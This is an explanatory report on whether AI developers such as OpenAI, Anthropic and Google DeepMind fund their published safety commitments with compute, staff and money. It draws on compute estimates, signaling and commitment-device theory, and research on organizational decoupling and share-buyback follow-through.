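# Do AI developers back their safety commitments with compute, staff and money?

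## What does it mean to tie a safety commitment to resources?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made many public promises about safety. Some appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which a developer explains how it will test for, limit and respond to severe risks from its most capable models. Others are single pledges made at a government summit or in a company announcement. A developer ties a promise to resources, making it a resource commitment, when it states how much compute (the processing capacity of AI chips), staff or money it will devote to the work.

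Outsiders have few other ways to tell whether a developer means what it has promised. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report* with experts nominated by more than 30 countries, found few external assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks. Most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard audit exists. The Future of Life Institute, which grades leading developers twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), is more critical. It concludes that the reassuring public messages from leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct, making stated commitments a poor guide to practice.

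Resources are a second, limited kind of evidence. They help show whether a developer means a promise and how the developer ranks it against other projects that need the same chips and people, but they do not show whether the safety work succeeds. A well-funded team can spend years on a method that fails, and a small budget is not a sign of neglect if a cheap safeguard works well.

### Safety frameworks

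METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. Many were slow to write them. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, 2025). The twelve in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42.

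It is still fair to say that about a dozen developers have published safety frameworks, but some large ones have not. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.ai. When the Future of Life Institute graded nine leading developers in July 2026, it found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and told Mistral to publish a full one.

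Most frameworks cover a few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own in harmful ways. They usually center on conditional promises, which Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a CBRN weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time.

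Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, obliges large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) reports that the law's first duties took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers also revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions of Anthropic's framework from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, including four new versions between February and May 2026. Anyone who wants to hold a developer to a promise therefore has to say which version contained it.

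### Compute

Compute is the largest of the three resources. Developers run large fleets of AI chips, which analysts count in equivalents of one common model, Nvidia's H100. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI (by then SpaceXAI) 0.6 million. These estimates have wide margins of error, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

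A developer can put those chips to four uses that matter here:

- **Final training runs** produce the models that the company releases under a name.
- **Research experiments** come before them: trial runs at smaller scale, tests of new ideas, the generation of artificial training data, and whole models that the company never releases.
- **Serving customers**, which engineers call inference, means running finished models to answer requests.
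- **Safety monitors** are additional programs that read what goes into a model and what comes out, and flag or block what is dangerous.

The first two together make up AI research compute. Safety research and capability research, which aims to make models more capable, both use it and compete for the same chips. Safety research needs compute because a researcher who wants to know whether a model will deceive its users has to run that model many times and often has to train altered copies.

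Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, the three developers for which it found enough data. Its Anthropic estimates, which it calls somewhat speculative, are based on press reports of the company's own projections. The reports gave $4.1 billion for training, which Epoch AI treated as Anthropic's total spending on AI research compute. They also gave a gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue, from which Epoch AI inferred that serving customers cost the other 60 percent. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, are more reliable because both companies had to disclose their finances when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

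| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| AI research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
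| Other | counted with staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

AI research compute was the largest single item at all three. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between research and serving customers in 2025, and that research took a larger share in 2024.

The final training run gets more public attention than any other part of AI research compute, but it is a small part of the total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the computation behind each released model, converted it into chip-hours and priced those at $1.50 to $3.00 each. They then compared the result with the company's spending on research compute over a matching period. Final runs made up 12.3 percent of the total at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6 percent, or about $500 million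 out of $5 billion. Three companies are a small sample, and each estimate has wide error bars; without one family of video models, MiniMax's figure falls to about 12 percent. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle for longer than final runs do, so final runs' share of actual computation is probably larger than their share of spending, though they still accounted for a minority of spending at all three companies.

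None of these breakdowns has a line for safety. Safety experiments are counted under AI research compute, and the cost of monitors is presumably included in the cost of serving customers. Bengio and colleagues rate filters on inputs and outputs as very effective against accidents and misuse, but note that they need extra compute. A filter that checks every request also costs more to run as customers send more requests.

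A safety share, the part of a stated total that goes to safety, therefore has no clear meaning until both the part and the total are defined. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's 2025 accounts spent $410 million on compute for safety research. It could truthfully report this as 10 percent of its AI research compute, 6 percent of all its compute or 4 percent of its expenses. If its final training runs took up the same fraction of research compute as OpenAI's did in 2024, it could also truthfully say that it spent more on safety than on training the models it released.

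### Staff and money

Headcounts and budget lines look simpler than chip-hours, but they are harder to compare between companies.

Safety staff are hard to count largely because companies differ on whom to include. A safety team might include only researchers who study how models go wrong, or also the engineers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests, the people who protect it from theft, the moderators who ban abusive accounts and the staff who write policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba Cloud spreads its safety work over the team behind its Qwen models and its parent company's security team, so a count of people with "safety" in their job titles could miss a good part of it. A company that moved the same people into one department would look more committed without doing any more safety work.

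A laboratory's resources are also harder to measure when it is part of a larger company. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own huge numbers of chips and use many of them for other work, which is why Epoch AI's ranges for those two are so wide. Staff are similarly hard to count when a parent company's lawyers or security engineers spend part of their time working for the laboratory.

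Differences in accounting also make companies hard to compare. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other costs. Epoch AI's totals also include pay in shares, which can make two teams of equal size look very different in cost. Denain and Wu point out that Z.ai's published research figure covers fees paid to outside suppliers of compute but leaves out hardware the company owns. A change within one company, measured the same way each year, is usually better evidence than a ranking of several companies.

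### The test

The test has two parts. The first, which requires only the text of the promise, is to check whether it specifies an amount, a total, a period and a responsible person.

The amount should be considered alongside the total, and the period matters more in this industry than in most because budgets grow so fast. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Had the company promised in 2023 to spend a flat $43 million a year on compute for safety, that would have been a tenth of its compute budget at the time. At the rate of late 2026, it could keep the same promise with about a thousandth of its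 budget.

A responsible person has the authority to allocate the chips and can be asked a year later where they went. Without one, a promise can lapse through a series of small scheduling decisions that nobody sees as breaking it. The Future of Life Institute found a gap of this kind at Google DeepMind, where it could not tell which internal body can halt a release independently of the top executives.

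The second part of the test is whether the resources then arrive. The evidence has to come from company accounts, stock-market filings, published research, or staff and former staff who describe what they received. Often there is none, because developers treat their allocation of chips as a trade secret for ordinary commercial reasons. A developer may fund its safety work generously without publishing a figure, so the answer will sometimes be "unknown", which is different from "no". But if a company could easily publish a number and chooses not to, that still counts somewhat against it.

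### Promises of inputs and promises of conduct

The test applies most clearly to promises to commit a set amount of resources, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its compute. Safety frameworks mostly contain promises about conduct, such as not releasing a model unless certain conditions are met. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine set conditions for halting a model's release and eight for halting its development.

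There is a good argument for preferring promises about conduct to promises about resources. The public wants dangerous models kept off the market, not money spent for its own sake, and a developer could keep a promise about resources by using compute on trivial experiments. But keeping a promise about conduct also takes funding, which its wording tends to obscure.

A hypothetical developer, Larch, promises not to release any model unless tests show that it gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. To test this properly, Larch needs, say, six specialists for two months and 300,000 chip-hours. The specialists have to put the model through long tasks repeatedly. They have to do the same with versions retrained not to refuse, because a refusal can hide an ability that a determined user would get at. If the tests go badly, Larch also needs a filter on every customer's requests.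 At 4 percent of a $500 million annual bill for serving customers, the filter would cost another $20 million a year.

Now suppose that Larch's budget provides two specialists, two weeks and 20,000 chip-hours. They test the model in a few ways, find nothing alarming and report that. Larch releases the model on schedule and has kept its promise, although the tests were too weak to have caught the danger. Under an if-then commitment, the less a developer spends on testing for the condition that triggers its promised response, the less often it has to pay for that response. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks state an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate a model.

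Suppose instead that the two specialists get lucky and find the ability, but nobody has budgeted for the filter. Larch must then either hold back a finished model while it builds the filter, and lose the revenue, or rewrite the promise. For a promise of conduct, the two-part test therefore applies to the budget the promise depends on. It covers what Larch has set aside for testers, chip-hours and filters, over what period and under whose authority, and whether the testers had these resources before the release date.

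## Why might spending reveal more than words?

Larch, the hypothetical developer, could publish its promise about biological weapons in an afternoon, whether or not it meant to pay for the testing. Hiring six specialists for two months is harder to fake. Economists and political scientists have worked out when an observer can learn something from such a difference, mainly by studying job applicants and states in a crisis. Their models are simple but give exact conditions, and AI developers do not obviously meet all of them.

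### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement the speaker can make without giving anything up, whether or not it is true. It can still carry information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who does not. The sender chooses a message, the receiver acts on it, and the action affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behavior alone, the sender divides the range of possible facts into blocks and reveals only which block the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof in a *Corrigendum*, and the theorem still holds.

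A textbook example shows why a developer that wants more trust than it deserves can credibly give only a rough account of its priorities. Suppose its true priority for safety lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the public wants to give it exactly that much trust. The developer wants 0.1 more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the trust given and the trust it wants given. The public couldn't take exact reports at face value, because every developer would add a little and the public would learn to subtract it. The most informative arrangement has two messages, "low" for priorities below 0.3 and "high" for those above. The public responds to each message with trust equal to the average priority in that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 wants trust of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so developers below 0.3 prefer to say "low"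 and those above prefer to say "high". If the developer wanted 0.25 more trust than it deserved, its messages would carry no information.

Crawford and Sobel showed that talk is generally more informative when the two sides want more similar things. Developers and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, so a safety framework probably conveys some rough information, such as which dangers the company takes seriously. They agree less on how much compute to take away from capability research. Careful and careless developers would both like outsiders to think them careful, so what they say about their own carefulness deserves little weight.

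A second branch of the theory assumes that the speaker can stay silent but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces it to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. If an auditor could certify any developer's safety share, the developer with the highest share would publish it. The next highest would then publish too, to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until only the developer with the lowest share had a reason to stay silent. A missing figure therefore counts against a company, though less so where trade secrecy could explain the silence.

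### Costly signals

A costly signal is an action that is easier for a sincere party to take than for an insincere one. Spence (1973) introduced the idea in *Job Market Signaling* to explain why employers pay for education when they cannot observe ability. In his example, less productive workers produce 1 and more productive workers produce 2. A level of education y costs less productive workers y and more productive workers only y/2, in money and effort together. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y\* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers choose no education if 2 − y\* is below 1, and more productive workers choose y\* if 2 − y\*/2 is above 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

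Employers can learn something from a person's choice of education only because education costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice.

Safety spending can fit this pattern because a sincere developer wants the research for its own sake. Suppose the public does not know whether Larch is sincere. Being believed is worth 10 to Larch either way, in customers, recruits and lighter regulation. For each percentage point of compute it moves from capability research to safety, Larch loses 1.25 in progress. An insincere Larch bears that full loss, but a sincere one gets back 0.75 in research it values, so its net loss is 0.5. The table shows what each kind of developer gains if the public believes only those that devote at least a given share of compute to safety.

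| Share the public demands | Net gain if sincere | Net gain if insincere |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 8% | 6 | 0 |
| 12% | 4 | −5 |
| 20% | 0 | −15 |
| 24% | −2 | −20 |

If being believed requires spending 5 percent, both sincere and insincere developers will spend it, and the public cannot tell them apart. An insincere developer would rather not be believed than spend more than 8 percent, while a sincere one does no worse by spending up to 20 percent. A share above 8 and up to 20 percent therefore separates the two, provided that the public can verify it. Without verification, both kinds would announce 12 percent, because the announcement costs nothing, and the public still could not tell them apart.

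Spence drew some awkward conclusions from his model that also apply here. Raising the threshold within the band does not improve the sorting. The public learns no more from a commitment of 19 percent than from one of 9 percent, although the larger commitment supports more research. Signals can also fail if the available amounts are too far apart. If Larch could verifiably commit only 5 percent or 25 percent, because its chips sit in a few large clusters, both kinds would choose 5 percent.

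An industry norm for safety spending can persist even if compliance reveals nothing about which developers are sincere. Suppose half of all developers are sincere, and the public gives half credit, worth 5, to any developer that meets the norm and none to the others. Sincere and insincere developers will then both meet any norm up to 4 percent, so the public cannot use compliance to tell them apart. A small safety share adopted by the whole industry might do a lot of good, but it would be poor evidence about any one company.

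Spence also noted that education may stop working as a signal if it is too productive relative to its cost, because everyone will buy it. Some safety work has the same problem. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it easier to sell, and business customers may insist on filters anyway, so even an insincere developer would fund both. Spending on research with no obvious commercial return, such as studying whether a model would deceive its own developer, is better evidence of sincerity, though it may not be the most useful spending.

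AI developers have more reason to make honest statements than the workers in Spence's model. Spence chose a market in which people appear once or seldom, so they have no reason to build a reputation for honesty. The leading AI developers are few, and the same regulators and journalists watch them year after year, so a false statement can hurt them later.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a state can make a threat believable. The state can sink costs by spending money now, for example to mobilize troops. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down, for example through punishment by voters who heard the leader make the threat.

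Compute that a developer has already used for safety is a sunk cost, because the developer can't recover the chip-hours. But a developer that buys a cluster for its safety team and reassigns it a month later has sunk very little. A pledge to spend a fifth of compute over the next four years has cost nothing yet, and it ties the developer's hands only to the extent that breaking it would hurt the developer. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, reads Fearon's distinction between sinking costs and tying hands as one between signaling and commitment. Past spending is evidence of what the developer wanted when it spent, while a binding pledge changes what it will want to do later.

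The signaling example can also show how large the penalty for breaking a pledge must be. Suppose Larch is insincere and has pledged 20 percent of next year's compute. The public believed the pledge, so Larch already has the 10 it gains from being believed. Keeping the pledge will cost 20 × 1.25 = 25, so Larch will keep it only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is at least 25. With an even chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 50, five times what Larch gained from being believed. With a one in ten chance, it must be at least 250.

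Weaker enforcement can still deter false pledges. A developer that plans from the start to break its pledge gains 10 by making it, so an expected penalty above 10 is enough to stop it from pledging. But if the penalty is below 25, a developer that pledged in good faith and later stopped caring will still break its pledge.

In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff, whether they sink costs or tie their hands. On average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon noted that bluffing does not seem so rare in practice. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers one possible reason. Mobilizing an army costs money whatever happens, but it also raises the chance of winning, so it both sinks costs and ties hands, and bluffing becomes possible in a model with both effects. Building a large safety laboratory is somewhat similar, since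 it costs money now and makes later safety work cheaper.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's two categories, sunk costs and tied hands, leave out half the possibilities. A cost can fall now or later, and it may or may not depend on what the signaler does next, which gives four combinations. Installment costs are fixed costs that come due in the future, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are paid now, but the signaler can offset them by following through. A multi-year compute pledge looks most like installment costs. Quek notes that the signaler may stop paying these, so installment costs may need tied hands to support them. Sunk costs don't have this problem because they have already been paid.

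Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that one country had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. The averages were:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
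| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, a small cost made a threat no more credible than a free one. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may look like a lack of resolve. A large installment cost also produced no statistically significant gain over a free threat. Only reducible costs raised credibility whether they were small or large.

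Comparing the rows too closely would be unwise, because the wording alone must have changed the ratings a good deal. A cost of zero is the same under all four descriptions, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The respondents were also judging a hypothetical war and knew the costs for certain. Still, the pattern in the middle column is a reasonable warning to a company that hopes to buy trust with a symbolic budget.

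Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The paper counts public commitments to test models as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Its examples of installment costs include tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers, which are close to what a verified safety share would require. Investment in models whose workings people can interpret is an example of a reducible cost, because the developer pays early and may recover the money later.

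One of the report's three case studies covers companies that released large language models. It contrasts GPT-4's system card, in which OpenAI described the model's risks and limits, with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. The study treats the revenue that Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. That seems right, but outsiders could not see how much revenue Anthropic gave up, and they could not easily tell its decision from a delay made for ordinary reasons. CSET also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that officials can misread a signal if they lack the context.

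### Commitment devices

A developer can try to make a pledge believable by limiting its own freedom to break it. A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that removes a later choice or gives someone something to lose by breaking a promise. Thomas Schelling explained why anyone would want one in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He describes a kidnapper who loses his nerve and would like to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises not to, but both know that he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something disgraceful, or do something disgraceful in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then expose him if he went to the police, and this vulnerability helps the victim because it gives the kidnapper a reason to trust his promise and release him.

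Even people who make a promise in good faith may later have reason to break it. *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives the example of a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will not build dams there. People foresee that once there are houses to protect, dams will be worth the money, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. The government's plan was the best one available, but it fails because the government will not want to carry it out once the houses are there.

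A sincere developer can also gain by breaking its pledge. In the worked example, a 20 percent share has a net cost of 10 even for a developer that values the research. Before the pledge, the benefit of being believed makes up for that cost. Afterwards, the public believes the developer whether or not it spends the compute, so it could save 10 by quietly spending less. A sincere developer may therefore want somebody to hold it to its word.

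Oliver Williamson's 1983 article on credible commitments uses "hostage" to mean anything valuable that one party puts at risk to support a bargain. Larch could offer one by depositing money with an independent body and getting it back only if an auditor confirmed the promised share. If the auditor had an even chance of catching a shortfall, the deposit would need to be 50 to hold an insincere Larch to a 20 percent pledge. Williamson also noted that the holder may be tempted to keep the hostage. The best hostage is therefore valuable to the giver and worthless to the holder, which suggests that neither the auditor nor the body holding the deposit should receive the money if it is forfeited.

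In a 2010 review, Gharad Bryan, Dean Karlan and Scott Nelson divided commitment devices into hard ones, which attach real economic penalties or rewards to the outcome, and soft ones, whose consequences are mainly psychological. Larch's deposit would be a hard commitment. A public pledge with no money behind it is closer to a soft one, though a company can lose customers or staff through embarrassment.

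*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, describes the best-known trial of a commitment device, which took place at a bank in the Philippines. The researchers surveyed 1,777 existing and former customers and offered a random 710 of them an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so its only attraction was the lock. Of those 710 customers, 202 (28.4 percent) opened one. After twelve months, average savings balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account than in the control group. That comparison includes people who turned the account down, so the difference does not simply reflect thriftier people choosing to join.

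Commitment devices can evidently change behavior, and some people want them enough to accept a restriction for nothing in return. But more than two-thirds of those who received the offer refused it. The bank's customers also had an outside party that held their money and would not give it back early, which a developer usually lacks. A company that writes a minimum safety budget into its own policy can generally rewrite the policy.

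### When is a fixed minimum better than discretion?

A developer that binds itself too tightly can't respond to events. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) works out the best compromise between commitment and flexibility for a person who is tempted to spend too much. He divides his resources between consumption now, c, and savings, k. When he chooses, he maximizes θU(c) + βW(k), where U and W are the values of consuming and saving, θ is how badly he needs the money now, and β, which is below 1, reflects temptation. Beforehand, he would have wanted to maximize θU(c) + W(k). His earlier and later selves agree that a real need justifies spending more, but disagree about how much to spend at each level of need.

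If outsiders could observe the person's level of need, θ, a contract could state the right amount for each level. In the model only the person knows it, so the contract can only limit his options. Amador and colleagues found that the best set of limits always includes a minimum level of savings. When the person claims a very great need, he wants to spend more than his earlier self would have approved at any possible level of need. Flexibility has no benefit for claims that high, so everyone should face the same minimum.

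A floor with complete freedom above it is the best rule if and only if the distribution of needs meets a further condition. If F is the distribution of θ and f is its density, the relative frequency of each level of need, then F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) must never fall as θ rises, up to the point where the floor starts to bind. For a smooth density, a 1 percent rise in θ can reduce the frequency by at most about (2 − β)/(1 − β) percent. When β is 0.8, this limit is a generous 6 percent, and a flat or rising density always meets the condition. If the condition fails, the best rule is more complicated than a floor.

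As a made-up example, suppose Larch divides its compute between capability research, c, and safety research, k, with U(c) = ln c and W(k) = 0.25 ln k. The pressure to race ahead, θ, is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5, and β is 0.8. Planning in advance, Larch would want a safety share between 14 percent, under the greatest pressure, and 33 percent, under the least. Deciding at the time, it would choose between 12 and 29 percent. The best floor on the safety share is 16.7 percent, which raises Larch's share half the time. At a pressure of 1.1, the floor raises the share from 15.4 to 16.7 percent, closer to the 18.5 percent Larch originally wanted. At a pressure of 1.5, it forces the share slightly above the 14 percent Larch would have planned, because the same floor applies at every level of pressure. If temptation is stronger, with β at 0.6, the best floor rises to 18.9 percent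 and raises Larch's share six times in seven.

A minimum safety share resembles this floor. It guards against a predictable pull toward capability research, while leaving the developer free to spend more and allowing for pressures that only the company can see. Amador and colleagues suggest applications beyond personal saving. One is a cap on public spending, for governments that value spending more than their citizens do. Another concerns people whose consumption harms others, which is probably closer to AI because much of the harm from neglecting safety would fall on people outside the company.

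The comparison between savers and AI developers has limits. Savings are easy to measure, but a developer could meet its floor by relabeling ordinary engineering as safety research. The model also assumes that the floor can be enforced. A saver can put money into an asset that he cannot sell early, but compute has no obvious equivalent. The theorem also doesn't specify how high the floor should be. That depends on how strong the temptation is and how often real emergencies arise, and nobody has measured either for an AI developer. If emergencies could be arbitrarily severe, it might be best to have no floor.

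Later work has complicated the result. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the original propositions and showed that the best contract may sometimes require people who claim the greatest need to waste resources deliberately, or "burn money", which discourages false claims. A safety floor could similarly let a developer go below its minimum if it gave up something valuable in return. Halac and Yared studied governments whose circumstances persist from one year to the next, whereas the original result extended to many periods only when shocks were independent of each other. Competitive pressure on AI developers surely persists, so a rule that suits a single year may not suit a five-year period.

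### When spending misleads

A rich developer can appear sincere without giving up much. The band from 8 to 20 percent assumed that each point of compute costs every insincere developer 1.25. If one has so many chips, or such patient investors, that a point costs it only 0.4, it can spend 20 percent at a cost of 8 and collect the reward of 10. Only a share above 25 percent would cost it more than the reward, and an ordinary sincere developer stops at 20. Percentages partly correct for a company's size, but not for how badly it needs its last few chips. A company gives up almost nothing by lending its safety team machines that would otherwise sit idle. A small developer that is short of compute may care a great deal about safety and still spend little.

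The amount a developer must spend to be convincing also depends on what it stands to gain. If being believed is worth 30 because it might prevent a strict law, an insincere developer will pay for a share of up to 24 percent. The public should therefore be more skeptical of safety budgets that appear just as legislators are deciding what to do. Such spending still funds research, and people who care only about the research may not mind the motive, but they should if the spending is likely to stop after the vote.

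A developer can also drop a promise made in good faith because circumstances change. Promising safety work a fixed share of compute would serve a developer badly if the most useful work came to need more people and fewer chips, or if a new method needed less compute than the one it replaced. Anthropic cited competitive pressure and stalled federal regulation when it dropped its promise to pause development of models it judged dangerous, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026). Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer abandoned a pledge because its situation changed or only because its priorities did. The developer can make this easier to judge by stating in advance which events would release it from the pledge and what it would give up if it cited one of them.

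## How often do organizations fund what they announce?

AI developers have been making safety pledges only since about 2023, and few of those pledges have reached a deadline. Older industries have a longer record, and researchers have checked whether companies bought back the shares they said they would, whether managers received money for the strategies their superiors announced, and whether companies met their emissions targets. The rates of follow-through they found range from about one in ten to about four in five. Much of that spread exists because the studies counted different things, so knowing when organizations followed through is more useful than any single rate.

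### Policies without practice, and practice without results

Sociologists use the word decoupling for a gap between an organization's formal policy and its practice, or between its practice and the result the practice is meant to bring. The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which argued that organizations adopt many departments, programs and procedures because society expects a proper organization to have them. A hospital or company with the expected structure gains trust, money and a better chance of survival, even if the structure doesn't improve its work. When the structure gets in the way of the work, as it often does, the organization keeps it on paper while staff work as they see fit.

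Such a gap can last for years because few people look into it. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," as Meyer and Rowan put it. Outsiders tend not to inspect, since doing so would imply that they doubt the organization's competence or good faith. Meyer and Rowan did not consider this fraudulent, since staff often believe in the official policy and work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

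Their paper presents a theory developed from their work on schools and does not estimate how common decoupling is. It predicts decoupling in organizations whose output is hard to judge, such as schools, government offices and research units. An AI developer can judge its capability research by test scores and revenue, but it has no comparable way to tell whether a year of safety research made a catastrophe less likely. By this reasoning, its safety work is more prone to decoupling than the rest of the company.

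Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later distinguished two forms of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). Policy–practice decoupling is a gap between what an organization announces and what it does. In means–ends decoupling, the organization does what it announced, but the work has little connection to the goal. They argue that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and more serious problem, because organizations are under growing pressure to show that their practices match their policies.

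A resource test can detect policy–practice decoupling. If Larch promises six specialists to test for biological dangers and hires two, its payroll will show the shortfall. But if Larch hires all six and they spend two months on tests that could never have found the danger, the payroll won't show a problem. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly argues that researchers studying corporate social responsibility have to examine the effects of a company's activities as well as whether it carries them out.

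Measuring spending could worsen means–ends decoupling, in which an organization carries out an activity without knowing how it relates to the goal. Bromley and Powell warn that monitoring such activities makes organizations more complex, keeps them constantly reforming and often diverts resources from their main purpose. A developer that had to prove what share of its spending goes to safety might hire people to document it, or relabel other work as safety, without learning anything new about its models.

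A gap between policy and practice may also be unintended. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that companies under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Some managers took advantage of outsiders' inability to see what they were doing. Elsewhere, the gap emerged without a plan as managers tried to satisfy groups that wanted incompatible things. An AI developer's safety team could lose its chips in either way, and no one could tell which from chip-hours alone.

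### Companies that announced share repurchases

The best measurements of policy–practice decoupling concern a financial promise, the share repurchase program. A company's board authorizes it to buy back up to a certain number of its own shares. Investors usually welcome the announcement because it suggests that managers think the shares are cheap, and because the buyback would return cash that managers might otherwise waste on expansion or perks. But the typical program sets no dates, and the company can buy few of the shares or none.

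Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. These companies adopted 544 plans to buy back their own shares between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. On average, companies bought 9 percent of the shares available under a plan in each year it was open. Under plans from the preceding ten years, they had bought an average of about 43 percent of the authorized shares.

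Clifford Stephens and Michael Weisbach found much better follow-through. They studied 450 programs announced between 1981 and 1990, and estimated in a 1998 paper that companies bought 74 to 82 percent of the announced shares within three years. Companies did not yet have to report their purchases in detail, so researchers relied on commercial databases or inferred purchases from changes in the number of shares. The estimates range from under half to about four-fifths, even though these were listed companies promising to buy something that can be counted.

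Westphal and Zajac also asked which companies bought less than others. They measured the chief executive's power over the board by combining four facts: how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. They also looked at the company's own history and whether it shared directors with companies that had left their own plans unused. The table gives their main estimates as the effect of a typical difference between companies (one standard deviation).

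| If a company had more of this | Change in the share of the plan bought each year (average 9%) |
|---|---|
| Chief executive's power over the board | −0.4 percentage points |
| Directors shared with companies that left repurchase plans unused | −0.6 |
| Directors shared with companies that left executive incentive plans unused | −0.6 |
| Its own history of unused incentive plans | −0.4 |
| Ownership by pension funds, banks and other institutions | −0.4 |

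Their explanation is that a chief executive who dominates the board can keep the cash for his own projects, and that directors who have seen another company announce a plan and ignore it know this is possible. Sharing directors with such a company had a larger effect where the chief executive was powerful. The effects are real but small, and these facts would not let an outsider predict confidently what a given company would do.

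The result for institutional owners is surprising because these investors are thought to hold managers to account. It weakened and lost statistical significance in the fullest version of the analysis, but institutional owners still did not improve follow-through. Westphal and Zajac suggest that these investors were receptive to symbolic policies because they cared about the formal signs of good governance and found it hard to sell their large stakes.

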